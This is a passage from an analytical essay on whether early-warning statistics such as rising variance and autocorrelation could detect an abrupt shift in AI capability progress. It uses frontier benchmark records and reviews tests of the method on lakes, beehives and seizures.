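| 2 recovery times | 50 | 0.14 | 52% |
| 1 recovery time | 100 | 0.37 | 25% |
| 0.5 recovery times | 200 | 0.61 | 19% |
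| 0.1 recovery times | 1,000 | 0.90 | 15% |
| 0.01 recovery times | 10,000 | 0.99 | 14% |

When measurements are much further apart than the system's recovery time, the record holds almost no information about recovery. The approximation breaks down in the top row, where 660% means that the estimate is useless. Measuring several times per recovery time fixes the problem. Beyond that, ten times as many measurements reduce the estimate's error by about one percentage point, though they may also help average out measurement error. The estimate's error approaches √(2/N), where N is the number of recovery times the record covers, so halving it requires a record four times as long.

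Short records also make the estimate of φ too low on average. The analyst measures deviations from the mean of the window, and in a short window this mean follows the slow fluctuations. The remaining deviations change sign more often than the true ones, so the system seems to recover faster than it does. By Maurice Kendall's 1954 approximation, the average estimate is too low by about (1 + 3φ)/n. For φ = 0.67, that is 0.03 with 100 measurements but 0.33 with nine. Removing a trend makes the bias worse.

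### The frontier series

Epoch AI has published ECI scores for more than 200 models, using data from 1 September 2026. It marks 23 of them as state of the art at release, but it keeps separate lists for reasoning models and other models. Five of the 23 scored below a reasoning model that was already available. Combining the lists into a single series of records therefore leaves 18 entries, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

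Later releases may have added a few more. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another pair of models on 9 November. Three of the 18 are doubtful because they beat the previous record by less than half a point, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

On average, a new record came every ten weeks. But the gaps ranged from 16 days to almost a year, with a median of seven weeks. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led for roughly a year and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

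These uneven gaps also cause a problem, because φ depends on the time between observations as well as on the recovery rate. If AI progress has a recovery time of four months, roughly the lag of open models behind closed ones, φ should be about 0.88 across the shortest gap and 0.06 across the longest.

The gaps have also become shorter, averaging 107 days up to the end of March 2025 and 44 days after that. Without GPT-4's long lead, the earlier average is 66 days. If the recovery time stayed constant at four months, shortening the average gap from 66 to 44 days would raise φ from about 0.58 to 0.70. An analyst who treated the records as evenly spaced could therefore mistake a faster release schedule for critical slowing down.

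Filling the gaps by interpolation doesn't help. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, warn that interpolated points add artificial autocorrelation. Interpolating the 18 records to daily values would give more than 1,000 points, but nearly all of them would be determined by their neighbours.

### A worked example

Suppose a new record comes every seven weeks and the recovery time is four months. Then φ is about 0.67. If the recovery rate halves, φ rises to about 0.82, so the analyst has to detect an increase of 0.15.

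The 18 records divide into two separate windows of nine. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is

√((1 − 0.67²)/9 + (1 − 0.82²)/9) ≈ 0.31

which is twice the increase itself. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change about 12% of the time. The bias reduces the chance further, because the two estimates would average about 0.33 and 0.43, an increase of only 0.10. (Kendall's approximation is crude for nine observations, but the direction is right.)

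For an 80% chance of detection, the true increase has to be about 2.49 standard errors, 1.645 for the 5% test and 0.842 for the 80%. The number of records needed in each window is then

n ≈ 2.49² × ((1 − 0.67²) + (1 − 0.82²)) / 0.15² ≈ 250

At one record every seven weeks, two such windows would take about 67 years.

This calculation assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution, that records come at regular intervals, and that the scores contain no error. It also assumes that the recovery rate stays constant within each window, here more than 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with a system approaching a threshold. Boettiger and Hastings make the same objection to rolling windows in general, since the analyst tests for change by averaging over periods in which the system is treated as constant.

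Other choices improve the figures somewhat, but not enough:

- Variance is a little more sensitive than autocorrelation here, because it doubles when the recovery rate halves. It would need about 200 records per window, or 54 years in total, and the size of the random shocks would have to stay the same throughout.
- Continuous and perfect measurement would still take about 51 years, because the limit √(2/N) depends only on the number of recoveries.
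- A larger change is easier to detect. If the recovery rate fell to a tenth of its starting value, about 46 records per window would do, which is 12 years of data. But near a fold, the recovery rate falls that far only when the driver has covered 99% of the distance.

If a system recovered in one week instead of four months, the time series could cover a much shorter period, but only if observations were far more frequent. With one record every seven weeks, φ would be below 0.001.

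### How a fast driver shortens the record

At the present growth of compute, a threshold at 1,000 times today's level would be 4.3 years away, and only about 32 more records would arrive before compute reached it. The same period covers about 13 recovery times at the starting rate, compared with about 90 in the balance recording.

Those 32 records would also be unevenly informative. If stability depends on the logarithm of compute, the recovery rate halves over the first 24 records, and the rest of its decline occurs over the last eight. Most of the signal should appear in those last eight, which are too few for a separate window.

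Faster growth in compute would shorten the time series further. If compute grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the number of records would fall to 16 unless developers also released models more often. More frequent releases would restore the number of records but not the number of recoveries.

Even hundreds of measurements may not be enough. In simulations by van der Bolt and colleagues, the statistics missed about a third of the shifts when the driver crossed its whole range in 500 time steps, the fastest rate tested, even though the system recovered quickly.

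### Records can only rise

The frontier series contains only the models that beat every earlier one, but the calculations so far treat it as ordinary measurements of a fluctuating system. This selection changes what an analyst can learn from the series.

The frontier series includes only record scores, so it never falls, unlike a ball in a bowl, which moves both ways. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, both just below the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored the month before. Neither appears in the series, which would be the same if both had scored ten points lower.

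Removing the trend leaves residuals above and below zero, so the analyst can calculate their variance. But the residuals may fall only because the next record is slow to arrive. Suppose the analyst carries the best score forward from day to day and subtracts a trend of 14 points a year. The residual then falls steadily between records, by 1.9 points over seven weeks or 3.8 over 14, and jumps up when a new one arrives. The variance of this sawtooth is one-twelfth of the square of the fall, so doubling the time between records would quadruple the variance even if stability had not changed.

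The best score among many models also varies less than the best among a few, because one good result is enough to keep the maximum high. If scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the best of 100 would have about half the variance of the best of ten. More competitors could therefore make the frontier look more stable even if each developer's results were as erratic as before.

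A model of how developers produce and release AI systems might correct for this. But the analyst would have to estimate that model from the same small data set, and it would add assumptions about how often companies release systems and which ones they hold back.

### Overlapping windows

A rolling window gives more than two estimates, but they are far from independent. With 18 records and a window of nine, there are ten estimates, and neighbouring windows share eight of their nine records. One unusual model can affect up to nine of the ten estimates.

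The ordinary p-value for Kendall's tau does not account for this overlap, and it would make a tau of about 0.47 significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. But in series simulated from stable systems, Boettiger and Hastings found tau values spread fairly evenly over the whole range instead of clustered around zero. If the spread were exactly even from −1 to 1, about 27% of stable systems would have a tau above 0.47. One of their stable simulations reached a tau of 0.7 for autocorrelation.

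Measuring more often makes the ordinary significance test less reliable, because it adds window positions and so raises the apparent sample size, while the windows overlap even more. Boettiger and Hastings point out that a large enough data set will always produce a significant result, whether or not a warning signal is present.

Shuffling the observations to create a baseline is also wrong, because it destroys the autocorrelation that a stable system has. Surrogate series that preserve the autocorrelation avoid this problem, but they can't make up for having too few observations. With 18 records, a valid test would rarely detect anything.

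### Detection against false alarms

An analyst can always detect more shifts by lowering the alarm threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings measured this trade-off for three records: a simulated population under worsening conditions, an experiment in which researchers pushed a population of *Daphnia* (a small freshwater animal) towards collapse, and an Antarctic ice-core record leading up to a glaciation.

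They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold at a steady pace. They then simulated 500 series from each fitted model, so they knew which series were heading for a crash. They tested each series with the standard procedure and with a likelihood method, which compares how well the two models fit the series.

| Record | Points | Crashes detected at 5% false alarms: variance | The same: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | The same: likelihood |
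|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| *Daphnia* experiment | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that went off at random in 90% of cases would detect 90% of crashes and give a false alarm in 90% of the cases without a crash. Rising variance did only slightly better than this on the *Daphnia* record and no better on the ice core. Autocorrelation also did little better than chance on both.

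The *Daphnia* record, with 16 points, is the closest in length to the 18 AI records. The comparison is loose because the error rates depend on how fast the system is changing as well as on the number of points. But the experiment had advantages that AI lacks, since the researchers deliberately drove the population towards a crash and counted it directly.

The ice-core result shows that more points are not always enough. With 121 points, variance was useless, while the likelihood method, which uses all the information in the series instead of reducing it to one trend, made no errors in 1,000 simulated series. That score is a best case, because the series came from the same two models that the test compares, and a real climate record may not follow either. For the simulated population, however, the likelihood method gave slightly more false alarms than variance when the aim was to detect 90%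 of crashes.

Common model-selection scores, which reward fit to the data and penalise extra parameters, would have hidden these differences. Boettiger and Hastings found that one of them, the Akaike information criterion, favoured the approaching-crash model for all three records, but the criterion does not measure how often that choice would be wrong.

They also argue against choosing a 5% false-alarm rate out of habit, because it implies that failing to predict a catastrophe is better than raising a false alarm. This is a fair point for AI, where a missed warning could do far more harm than an unnecessary delay. But accepting more false alarms helps only if the indicator can distinguish systems approaching a crash from stable ones. A regulator who wanted to catch 90% of approaching crashes with an indicator as weak as the variance of the *Daphnia* record would also get false alarms from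 about four in five stable systems.

### Estimating a trend is easier

The same few records give a much better estimate of the pace of progress. The 13 records since September 2024 typically scatter by about 1.2 points around Epoch AI's trend line of 14 points a year. An ordinary straight-line fit gives a slope with a standard error of about 0.6 points a year, less than 5% of the slope itself.

The residuals from that line are weak evidence about stability. Their lag-1 autocorrelation, calculated from the published scores as if the records were evenly spaced, is about 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.28. A recovery time of four months would produce an estimate of about 0.3 on average, including the bias from removing the trend. The data are therefore compatible with both a four-month recovery and no memory at all. The variance of the last seven residuals is about 50% higher than that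 of the first six, but this is a weak warning sign because independent values with constant variance would show a rise of that size about one time in three.

Trends are easier to estimate than autocorrelation because a steady change accumulates. If records come at regular intervals, doubling their number also doubles the period they cover, and the error in the slope falls by about 65%, while the error in the autocorrelation falls by only 29%.

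Even so, the answer depends on the start date the analyst chooses. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model succeeds at in 50% of attempts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 196 days over the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. Growing from five hours to 160 hours, about a month of work, would take 32 months at the slowest rate and 15 months at the fastest.

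A constant growth rate would give roughly the same doubling time from any starting date, so the shorter times for later periods suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI tested this more formally and found that the pace of the ECI frontier rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It had extended the data back to December 2021 and cautions that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024.

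Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, tested how well the curve predicted later models, then added the next observation and repeated the test. For the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best. There was a jump between the two lines, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

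The result was much the same whether the series contained only record-setters, the main numbered releases of three large developers, or daily values. One of the daily versions used straight lines between records so that more frequent releases would not automatically look like faster progress. Interpolation is reasonable here because it preserves the trend, but it would invalidate an estimate of autocorrelation.

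The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

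A trend break like this is good evidence that the pace of progress changed, and it can show that an old forecast has become too slow. It doesn't measure recovery, because how quickly disturbances around the trend fade is separate from the trend's slope. Progress could accelerate while the system becomes more stable, less stable or neither.

The break also became clear only afterwards. Epoch AI published its comparison in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. Boettiger and Hastings distinguish this kind of analysis, which determines whether and when a change happened, from early warning, which must come before it. For planning, a late but reliable finding that progress has sped up may still be more useful than an alarm that is usually wrong.

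A break in the trend also does not show how progress will continue. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well as two straight lines did, so it could not estimate a precise growth rate. The two lines imply steady progress after the break, while some of the other curves keep getting steeper.

An analyst looking for critical slowing down would have to remove the break first. If progress went from 6 to 14 points a year about halfway through the series, a single straight line would miss the data by up to 3 points, well above the actual scatter. The residuals would have the same sign for many records in a row, which would be enough on its own to make the autocorrelation high. A flexible curve could follow the break, but with 18 records it would also follow many of the fluctuations the analyst wants to study.

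## False alarms and the record in real systems

Early-warning statistics can also signal a shift when none is coming. Chance trends in short series cause some false alarms, but false alarms also occur in long records. Some real shifts happen without a rise in either statistic. Researchers have tested the method on lakes, beehives and epileptic patients, mostly with poor results.

### Larger and longer disturbances

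Stronger disturbances raise the variance even when the recovery rate α is unchanged, so analysts usually check the autocorrelation too. That check fails if the disturbances start to last longer.

Suppose each disturbance fades at a rate β instead of vanishing at once. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then

(β·exp(−αΔ) − α·exp(−βΔ)) / (β − α)

Suppose a system always recovers at a rate of 1 per day and is measured once a day. If its disturbances lengthen from about a tenth of a day to two days, the autocorrelation rises from 0.41 to 0.85. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for this kind of noise, the variance also rises, to 7.3 times its earlier value, even if the disturbances are no stronger. An analyst who assumed independent disturbances would wrongly conclude that the recovery rate had fallen by about four fifths.

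In AI, a disturbance might be a chip shortage or a new training method that developers adopt one after another. If the effects of such disturbances began to last for more releases, both statistics would rise even if rivals still caught up as quickly as before.

Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show early-warning signals but never have a critical transition.

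### Choices made after seeing the data

Someone analysing AI progress could reasonably choose between two capability measures, two starting dates, a straight or a broken trend line, three window lengths, and variance or autocorrelation. That makes 48 possible analyses. If they were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm 91% of the time. They all use much the same data, so the true figure is lower, but probably still well above 5%.

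Even an honest analyst who sees nothing with one window, decides that it was too long and tries a shorter one has already run two tests.

Lehnertz (2024), in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, notes that analysts can easily tune a method to detect every past shift if nobody counts its false alarms. He recommends fixing the settings in advance and keeping them constant, because adjusting them window by window may produce a trend that reflects only the adjustments. An analyst can also correct for a search over settings afterwards by running the same search on every surrogate series and comparing the best result from the real data with the best from each surrogate.

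### The prosecutor's fallacy

A more subtle error comes from the choice of which records to study. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) explains it with a California criminal case, *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The defendant matched, and the lower courts found him guilty, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. A small chance that an innocent person matches doesn't mean that a matching person is unlikely to be innocent, because among millions of people, several innocent ones might match.

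Researchers who test early-warning statistics on historical collapses can find apparent warnings even in systems that were not losing stability. Suppose a ball sits in a bowl that never changes shape, and random knocks very occasionally push it over the rim. Because the slope pulls the ball back towards the bottom, it usually escapes only through a quick run of knocks in the same direction. During that run, each position is close to the one before it and far from the average, which raises both the autocorrelation and the variance. If a researcher collects only the records that end in an escape, nearly all of them will contain such a run at the end, where the last rolling windows pick it up.

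Boettiger and Hastings tested this with a simulated population of n individuals, in which births occur at a rate of Kn²/(n² + h²) and deaths at a rate of en + a. The population returns to a stable size after small losses but dies out if it falls below a threshold. The parameters K, h, e and a stayed constant, so there was no loss of stability to detect. Each run lasted 50,000 units of time, with an observation every 50 units.

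The population collapsed by chance in 266 runs. The paper gives the total as 20,000 runs in one place and 1,000 in another, but it also says that about 1% of simulations collapse this way, which fits the larger number. For each collapse, Boettiger and Hastings took the 500 time points leading up to it, ending the series while the population was still above the threshold, and calculated Kendall's tau for variance and autocorrelation in a window of half that length. They compared the results with those for series of the same length from all the simulations.

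The collapsed runs were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation, and many had a much higher tau than runs that survived under identical rules. A second population model showed the same kind of bias. Boettiger and Hastings do not give an overall false-alarm rate, so their result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

These populations did collapse after the alarms, but at the time of the forecast the pull back to the stable size was still strong, and most populations in the same position would have recovered. The forecaster would have been right only because the researcher had already discarded the populations that recovered.

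Cutting each record off earlier would remove the bias if one knew where the final run began. Finding that point requires knowing the stable state, which also moves if the system really is approaching a threshold. An earlier cut would also discard some of the true signal.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching a fold to each of the 266 runs and found no significant approach in any of them. Fitting a model tests for a more specific pattern than just any rise in variance, but they warn that it is still vulnerable to the fallacy. They see replication as the only full remedy, where an experimenter runs many copies of a system and keeps all of them.

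### Looking back at jumps in AI

A test of early-warning statistics on AI would select records by their outcome if it collected abrupt jumps, such as o3's result on FrontierMath, and looked for rising variance before each one. The study of historical collapses selects records in the same way.

A chance disturbance can push a population over a threshold, while a benchmark score usually jumps because developers have learned to do something new, although chance still affects which model comes out when. In both cases, the analyst has to decide where to cut the record. If scores on some test went from 2% to 10% to 25%, the 10% could belong to the jump or to the period before it. Counting it as part of the earlier period would raise the variance at the end of the record, and the apparent warning would be the first part of the jump itself.

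A fair test would include every benchmark in use over the period, even those where scores rose smoothly. Suppose scores jumped on 20 of 100 benchmarks, and variance rose before 12 of those jumps. If variance also rose on 48 of the 80 benchmarks without a jump, it is useless as a warning, because it rose in 60% of cases either way.

Even 20 jumps in test scores might be only one or two independent events. Reasoning models raised scores on many tests at about the same time, so counting those jumps separately would exaggerate the evidence.

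### Critical speeding up

Some systems recover faster as a shift becomes more likely, the opposite of critical slowing down. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe how this happens when a system's potential well narrows but stays equally deep.

If the bowl becomes k times narrower, its sides get steeper and the recovery rate rises by a factor of k². At half the width, the ball recovers four times as fast, the variance of its position falls to a quarter, and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.67 falls to 0.20. An analyst looking for critical slowing down would report that the system had become much more stable.

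The ball now escapes in a quarter of the time, on average. Its typical distance from the bottom has halved, but so has the distance to the rim, so its relative position is unchanged. It goes through its movements four times as fast, including the rare ones that take it over the rim.

Titus and colleagues simulated a species that loses territory to a competitor. As the territory shrinks, the gap narrows between the species' normal population and the level below which it dies out. Variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, yet all 5,000 simulated populations died out within 871 units of time.

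Falling statistics are no more reliable as a warning than rising ones. Both statistics fall when the bowl gets deeper and narrower, and both can rise when it gets deeper and wider, but the system becomes safer in either case. When the bowl flattens and narrows at once, the two effects can cancel out and leave no trend. Treating any change as a warning doesn't solve the problem, because counting falls as well as rises roughly doubles the number of false alarms at the same cut-off.

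An ordinary bifurcation can also occur without warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple ecological models in which the usual statistics give no warning before a collapse. A system with several variables loses stability in one particular direction, so a measurement that doesn't vary in that direction misses the change. They add that people often learn the necessary details of the system only after it has collapsed.

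### Nine lakes

Lakes are a natural place to test early-warning statistics because much of the theory of sudden ecological shifts comes from them. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) used long-term plankton counts from nine lakes, treating the algae and the small drifting animals as separate communities.

O'Brien and colleagues first classified which communities had been through a critical transition, and they call this classification a best guess. They required a sudden break over time, a matching break in the response to temperature and nutrients, and two distinct clusters of values. Only four of the 18 communities qualified. Some others had changed abruptly without meeting the criteria, so an abrupt change in a record is weak evidence for the kind of shift that the theory describes.

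They then split the counts into 286 series, mostly for single groups of related species. Of these, 44 came from communities heading for a critical transition and 242 did not. They tried 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasonal cycles, and kept the one that worked best on the lakes with known transitions. A forecaster could not do this kind of tuning, but they did it to give every method its best chance.

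The yearly series had a median length of 17 points, close to the 18 records in the frontier series. The standard rolling-window statistics were correct on only 29% of the yearly series, with a 95% interval of 14% to 51%. This is worse than guessing, but the interval just includes 50%, so the poor score may be partly chance. The baseline may also have lowered the score, because O'Brien and colleagues built it by shuffling each series, which makes false alarms more likely. On monthly data, the rolling-window statistics did about as well as guessing.

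Other methods mostly missed fewer shifts but raised more false alarms. The table shows two of them. EWSNet is a neural network trained on simulated transitions, and the combined indicator extracts the most strongly autocorrelated pattern from many plankton series at once.

| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, original scale | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, original scale | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
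| EWSNet, rescaled data | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, rescaled data | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| Combined indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Combined indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

Rescaling the data changed EWSNet from nearly always raising an alarm to rarely raising one. The combined indicator had the best overall record of those tested. But about 15% of the lake series were heading for a transition, and at the yearly rates in the table, an alarm would raise the probability of a transition only from 15% to 21%. If one series in 100 were heading for a transition, an alarm would raise the probability from 1% to about 1.5%.

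### Ten beehives

A study of honey bees had two advantages over the work on lakes: a comparison group and measurements every 20 minutes. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed ten hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

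Colony strength is hard to measure frequently, so the study used the temperature inside the hive, which healthy colonies keep near 35 °C in summer. The variance and autocorrelation of daily temperature often rose in the infested hives, but similar trends also appeared in the healthy ones.

Proverbio and colleagues scored each statistic on how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With daily data, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. With data every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. Average temperature, which does not rely on the theory of critical slowing down, did best on both data sets, at 0.57 and 0.66. But if each hive counts as one observation, the standard error with five hives in each group is about 0.19, so none of these scores differs clearly from guessing.

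For their alarm, Proverbio and colleagues chose the cut-off for average temperature that best separated collapsing hives from healthy ones, and required the signal to last at least five days. With the 20-minute data, the alarm went off in all five collapsing hives and all five healthy ones. With daily data, it went off in three of the collapsing hives and all five healthy ones. Some of the alarms in collapsing hives came several weeks before a sharp change in temperature, but a beekeeper could not have used them to tell which colonies were in danger.

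A simulation explains part of the failure. In standard models of a bee colony, a rising death rate among foragers leads to a bifurcation, and the statistics rise before it. But in a simulated record of one year, no lasting signal reached significance, whether measurements came every 0.1 days or every 200 days. With a record of 10,000 days, a signal became detectable after about 1,600 days if measurements came more often than every 100 days, but mites can destroy a colony in one or two years.

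The fluctuations in the real hives were also strongly correlated over time from the start, which leaves less room for autocorrelation to rise.

### Seizures and the limits of more data

Lack of data cannot explain the negative result in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019). The study used 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures. About 1,650 recording sites each took 200 readings a second. A single 20-second window contained about 4,100 readings, more than 200 times the number of records in the frontier series.

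For each site, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before seizures with their values at other times, leaving out the hour after each seizure began. They also tried pre-seizure periods of two hours, one hour and half an hour. To test against chance, they made 19 sets of false seizure times for each patient by shuffling the intervals between seizures. A site passed if the real times gave a stronger result than all 19 false sets.

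About 5% of sites, or 80, should pass by chance. 235 passed for autocorrelation and 190 for variance, although nearby sites can pick up the same activity and so are not independent. At most of these sites the statistics were lower before a seizure, the reverse of the predicted pattern. After further checks, Wilkat and colleagues still found slowing down in two or three patients, at 1% to 2% of their recording sites.

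Both statistics also followed a daily rhythm, probably linked to sleep. In a recording of a few hours, a normal evening could look like the approach to a seizure. The rhythm may explain some earlier reports of slowing down, and it could also hide a real signal.

Another possibility is that seizures are noise-induced or rate-induced, or involve a network of brain regions too complex for the simple theory. In that case, recording for longer or more often would not help. So even if AI developers published a capability score every day, an analyst would still need independent evidence that the expected shift was of a type that early-warning statistics can detect.

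### Where the signals did appear

Early-warning statistics have had some successes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe supporting evidence from experiments, past climate and models. The experiments include laboratory populations pushed towards extinction and a whole lake that Carpenter and others manipulated. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a few examples from outside the laboratory, including a resurgence of malaria in Kericho, Kenya, and tree deaths in North America's northern forests.

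Laboratory experiments provide the strongest of this evidence. An experimenter can change the driver slowly, keep untreated populations for comparison and report every population, whether or not it collapsed. This design avoids the prosecutor's fallacy, and the results show that critical slowing down occurs in living systems. They don't show that someone with a single record could have given a useful warning. On the *Daphnia* record discussed above, rising variance was barely better than a random alarm.

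Dakos and others found rising autocorrelation in past climate shifts. These shifts provide longer records, but humans did not control the driver. Researchers also study these periods because a shift occurred, so some of the apparent warnings may be chance fluctuations. Other abrupt climate changes show no slowing down, and Titus and colleagues cite Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) as an example.

Warning signals are also easier to interpret once the outcome is known. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signals in either bird species, but could not establish whether this was good news, because nobody knew whether the populations were about to crash. The study adds that conservation managers still have no rule for how large a rise in the warning statistics should worry them. Anyone watching AI progress would lack such a rule too.

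### Which safeguards a short series can support

If a new record came every seven weeks, the frontier series would grow from 18 points to about 26 in roughly a year. Some safeguards that proponents recommend would work with so few points, but most would not.

Fixing the analysis in advance does not use up any data. An analyst could publish the capability measure, the rule for which models count, the trend line, the window and the cut-off before looking at the residuals. This would prevent a search through 48 analyses, but it would not make the chosen analysis more sensitive.

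Surrogate series are harder to produce, because each method has to estimate what normal fluctuations look like from the same few points:

- Scrambling the timing of waves requires evenly spaced data. Even then, 26 points contain only 12 waves that can be shifted freely, and 18 points contain only eight.
- Drawing blocks at random works only if each block spans several recoveries. If recovery takes four months, a block of eight records spans about three, and 26 points contain only three such blocks.
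- Simulating from a fitted equation can allow for uneven gaps. Du Plessis and colleagues mention a version in which each value depends on the previous two, which may suit records with gaps better than scrambled waves. But the analyst has to supply the strength of the dependence, and the estimate from the frontier series is too vague to settle it.

The last method is the most practical. An analyst could repeat it for a range of plausible recovery times and accept only alarms that pass every time, though with so little data, few real warnings would pass.

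Lehnertz adds that passing a surrogate test rules out only the baseline used to generate the surrogates. Longer-lasting disturbances or a change in how a benchmark is scored could still have caused the result, rather than a loss of stability.

Combining several indicators helped a little in the lakes, where each community contained many species. In the frontier series, variance and autocorrelation would be calculated from the same 26 scores, so one unusual model could change both. A rise in both would therefore add little evidence beyond a rise in one, and longer disturbances could also cause it.

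Time limits are the easiest safeguard to adopt. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning with no date can never be wrong, so forecasters should say whether a shift will occur within a fixed period. Anyone could forecast, for example, that an abrupt change in AI will occur before the end of 2027. But judging the method would require many forecasts, with enough shifts and quiet periods to calculate detection and false-alarm rates. A single history of AI progress would provide very few shifts or quiet periods.

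Du Plessis and colleagues also point out that some decisions do not depend on a warning. A precaution that has no drawbacks and would help if a shift occurred is worth taking anyway. A warning matters when the precaution has major drawbacks, as a long pause in training would, and the false-alarm rate then matters most.

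## Noise in AI benchmarks and changes in how they are scored

Early-warning statistics measure scatter, and some of the scatter in benchmark scores comes from the test itself. The size of this measurement error changes as models improve and whenever someone corrects faulty problems, adds harder ones or revises the scoring rules. These changes can produce a false warning or hide a real one, even if the underlying system follows the theory.

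### Scores are noisiest in the middle of the scale

Suppose a benchmark has N problems, drawn at random from all the problems its authors might have written. A model that would solve a share p of that larger pool scores 1 or 0 on each problem, and one such result has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging N independent results gives a score with variance

p(1 − p)/N

This is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends of the scale.

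The best scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, have risen across almost the whole scale. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, according to the news site QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The table also includes a score of 48% for comparison.

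| Score | Problems | Standard deviation in points | Variance in squared points | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3.1 | 9.5 | 0.65 |
| 48% | 50 | 7.1 | 50 | 0.28 |
| 97.6% | 43 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

The variance rises fivefold as the score goes from 5% to 48%, then falls to about a ninth of that level. An analyst could read this as a system losing and later regaining stability, even though only the score's position on the scale has changed.

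Statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the two ends of the scale. As the last column shows, this reverses the pattern. In log-odds, the variance falls to about a fifth and then rises more than twelvefold. The conversion is rough at the ends, where a score of 5% means two or three solved problems. The fluctuations can therefore seem to grow or shrink depending on the units.

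If an evaluator reruns a model on the same problems, the scores vary less than the binomial formula implies, because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Suppose it solves half of 50 problems in 90% of attempts and the other half in 10%. Its average is 50%, but the standard deviation across runs is 4.2 points instead of the 7.1 the formula gives. The rest of the error comes from the choice of problems, and repeating the run does not reduce it. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels some of this error, to the extent that the same problems are hard for both.

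Real changes in ability also move the score more in the middle of the scale than near the ends. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. On the standard logistic curve, a small change in ability moves the score by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. The same small fluctuation in ability therefore moves the score by about five times as many percentage points at 48% as at 5%, and the resulting variance in the score is about 28 times as large.

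### Measurement error lowers the autocorrelation

Suppose each measured score is the true value plus an error that is unrelated to the next one. The errors add to the variance of the series but not to the covariance between successive values. Dividing the covariance by the larger variance gives

observed autocorrelation = φ × (real variance / total variance)

In the earlier example, φ is about 0.67. If half of the variance is real, the analyst observes an autocorrelation of about 0.33. If a longer test or more consistent scoring then raises the real share to 80%, the observed value rises to 0.54. That increase is larger than the 0.15 that halving the recovery rate would produce in perfect data. The analyst would conclude that recovery had slowed by more than 40%, even though only the measurements had improved.

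Worse measurements can hide a real decline in the recovery rate. Suppose that 80% of the observed variance is real at first, and that the recovery rate then halves while the typical measurement error doubles. The true autocorrelation rises from 0.67 to 0.82, but the observed autocorrelation rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

One defence is to require both statistics to rise. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) describes an earlier, similar proposal that agreement between a variance-based and an autocorrelation-based indicator justifies using them. The first example would fail this test, because better measurements raise the autocorrelation but lower the variance.

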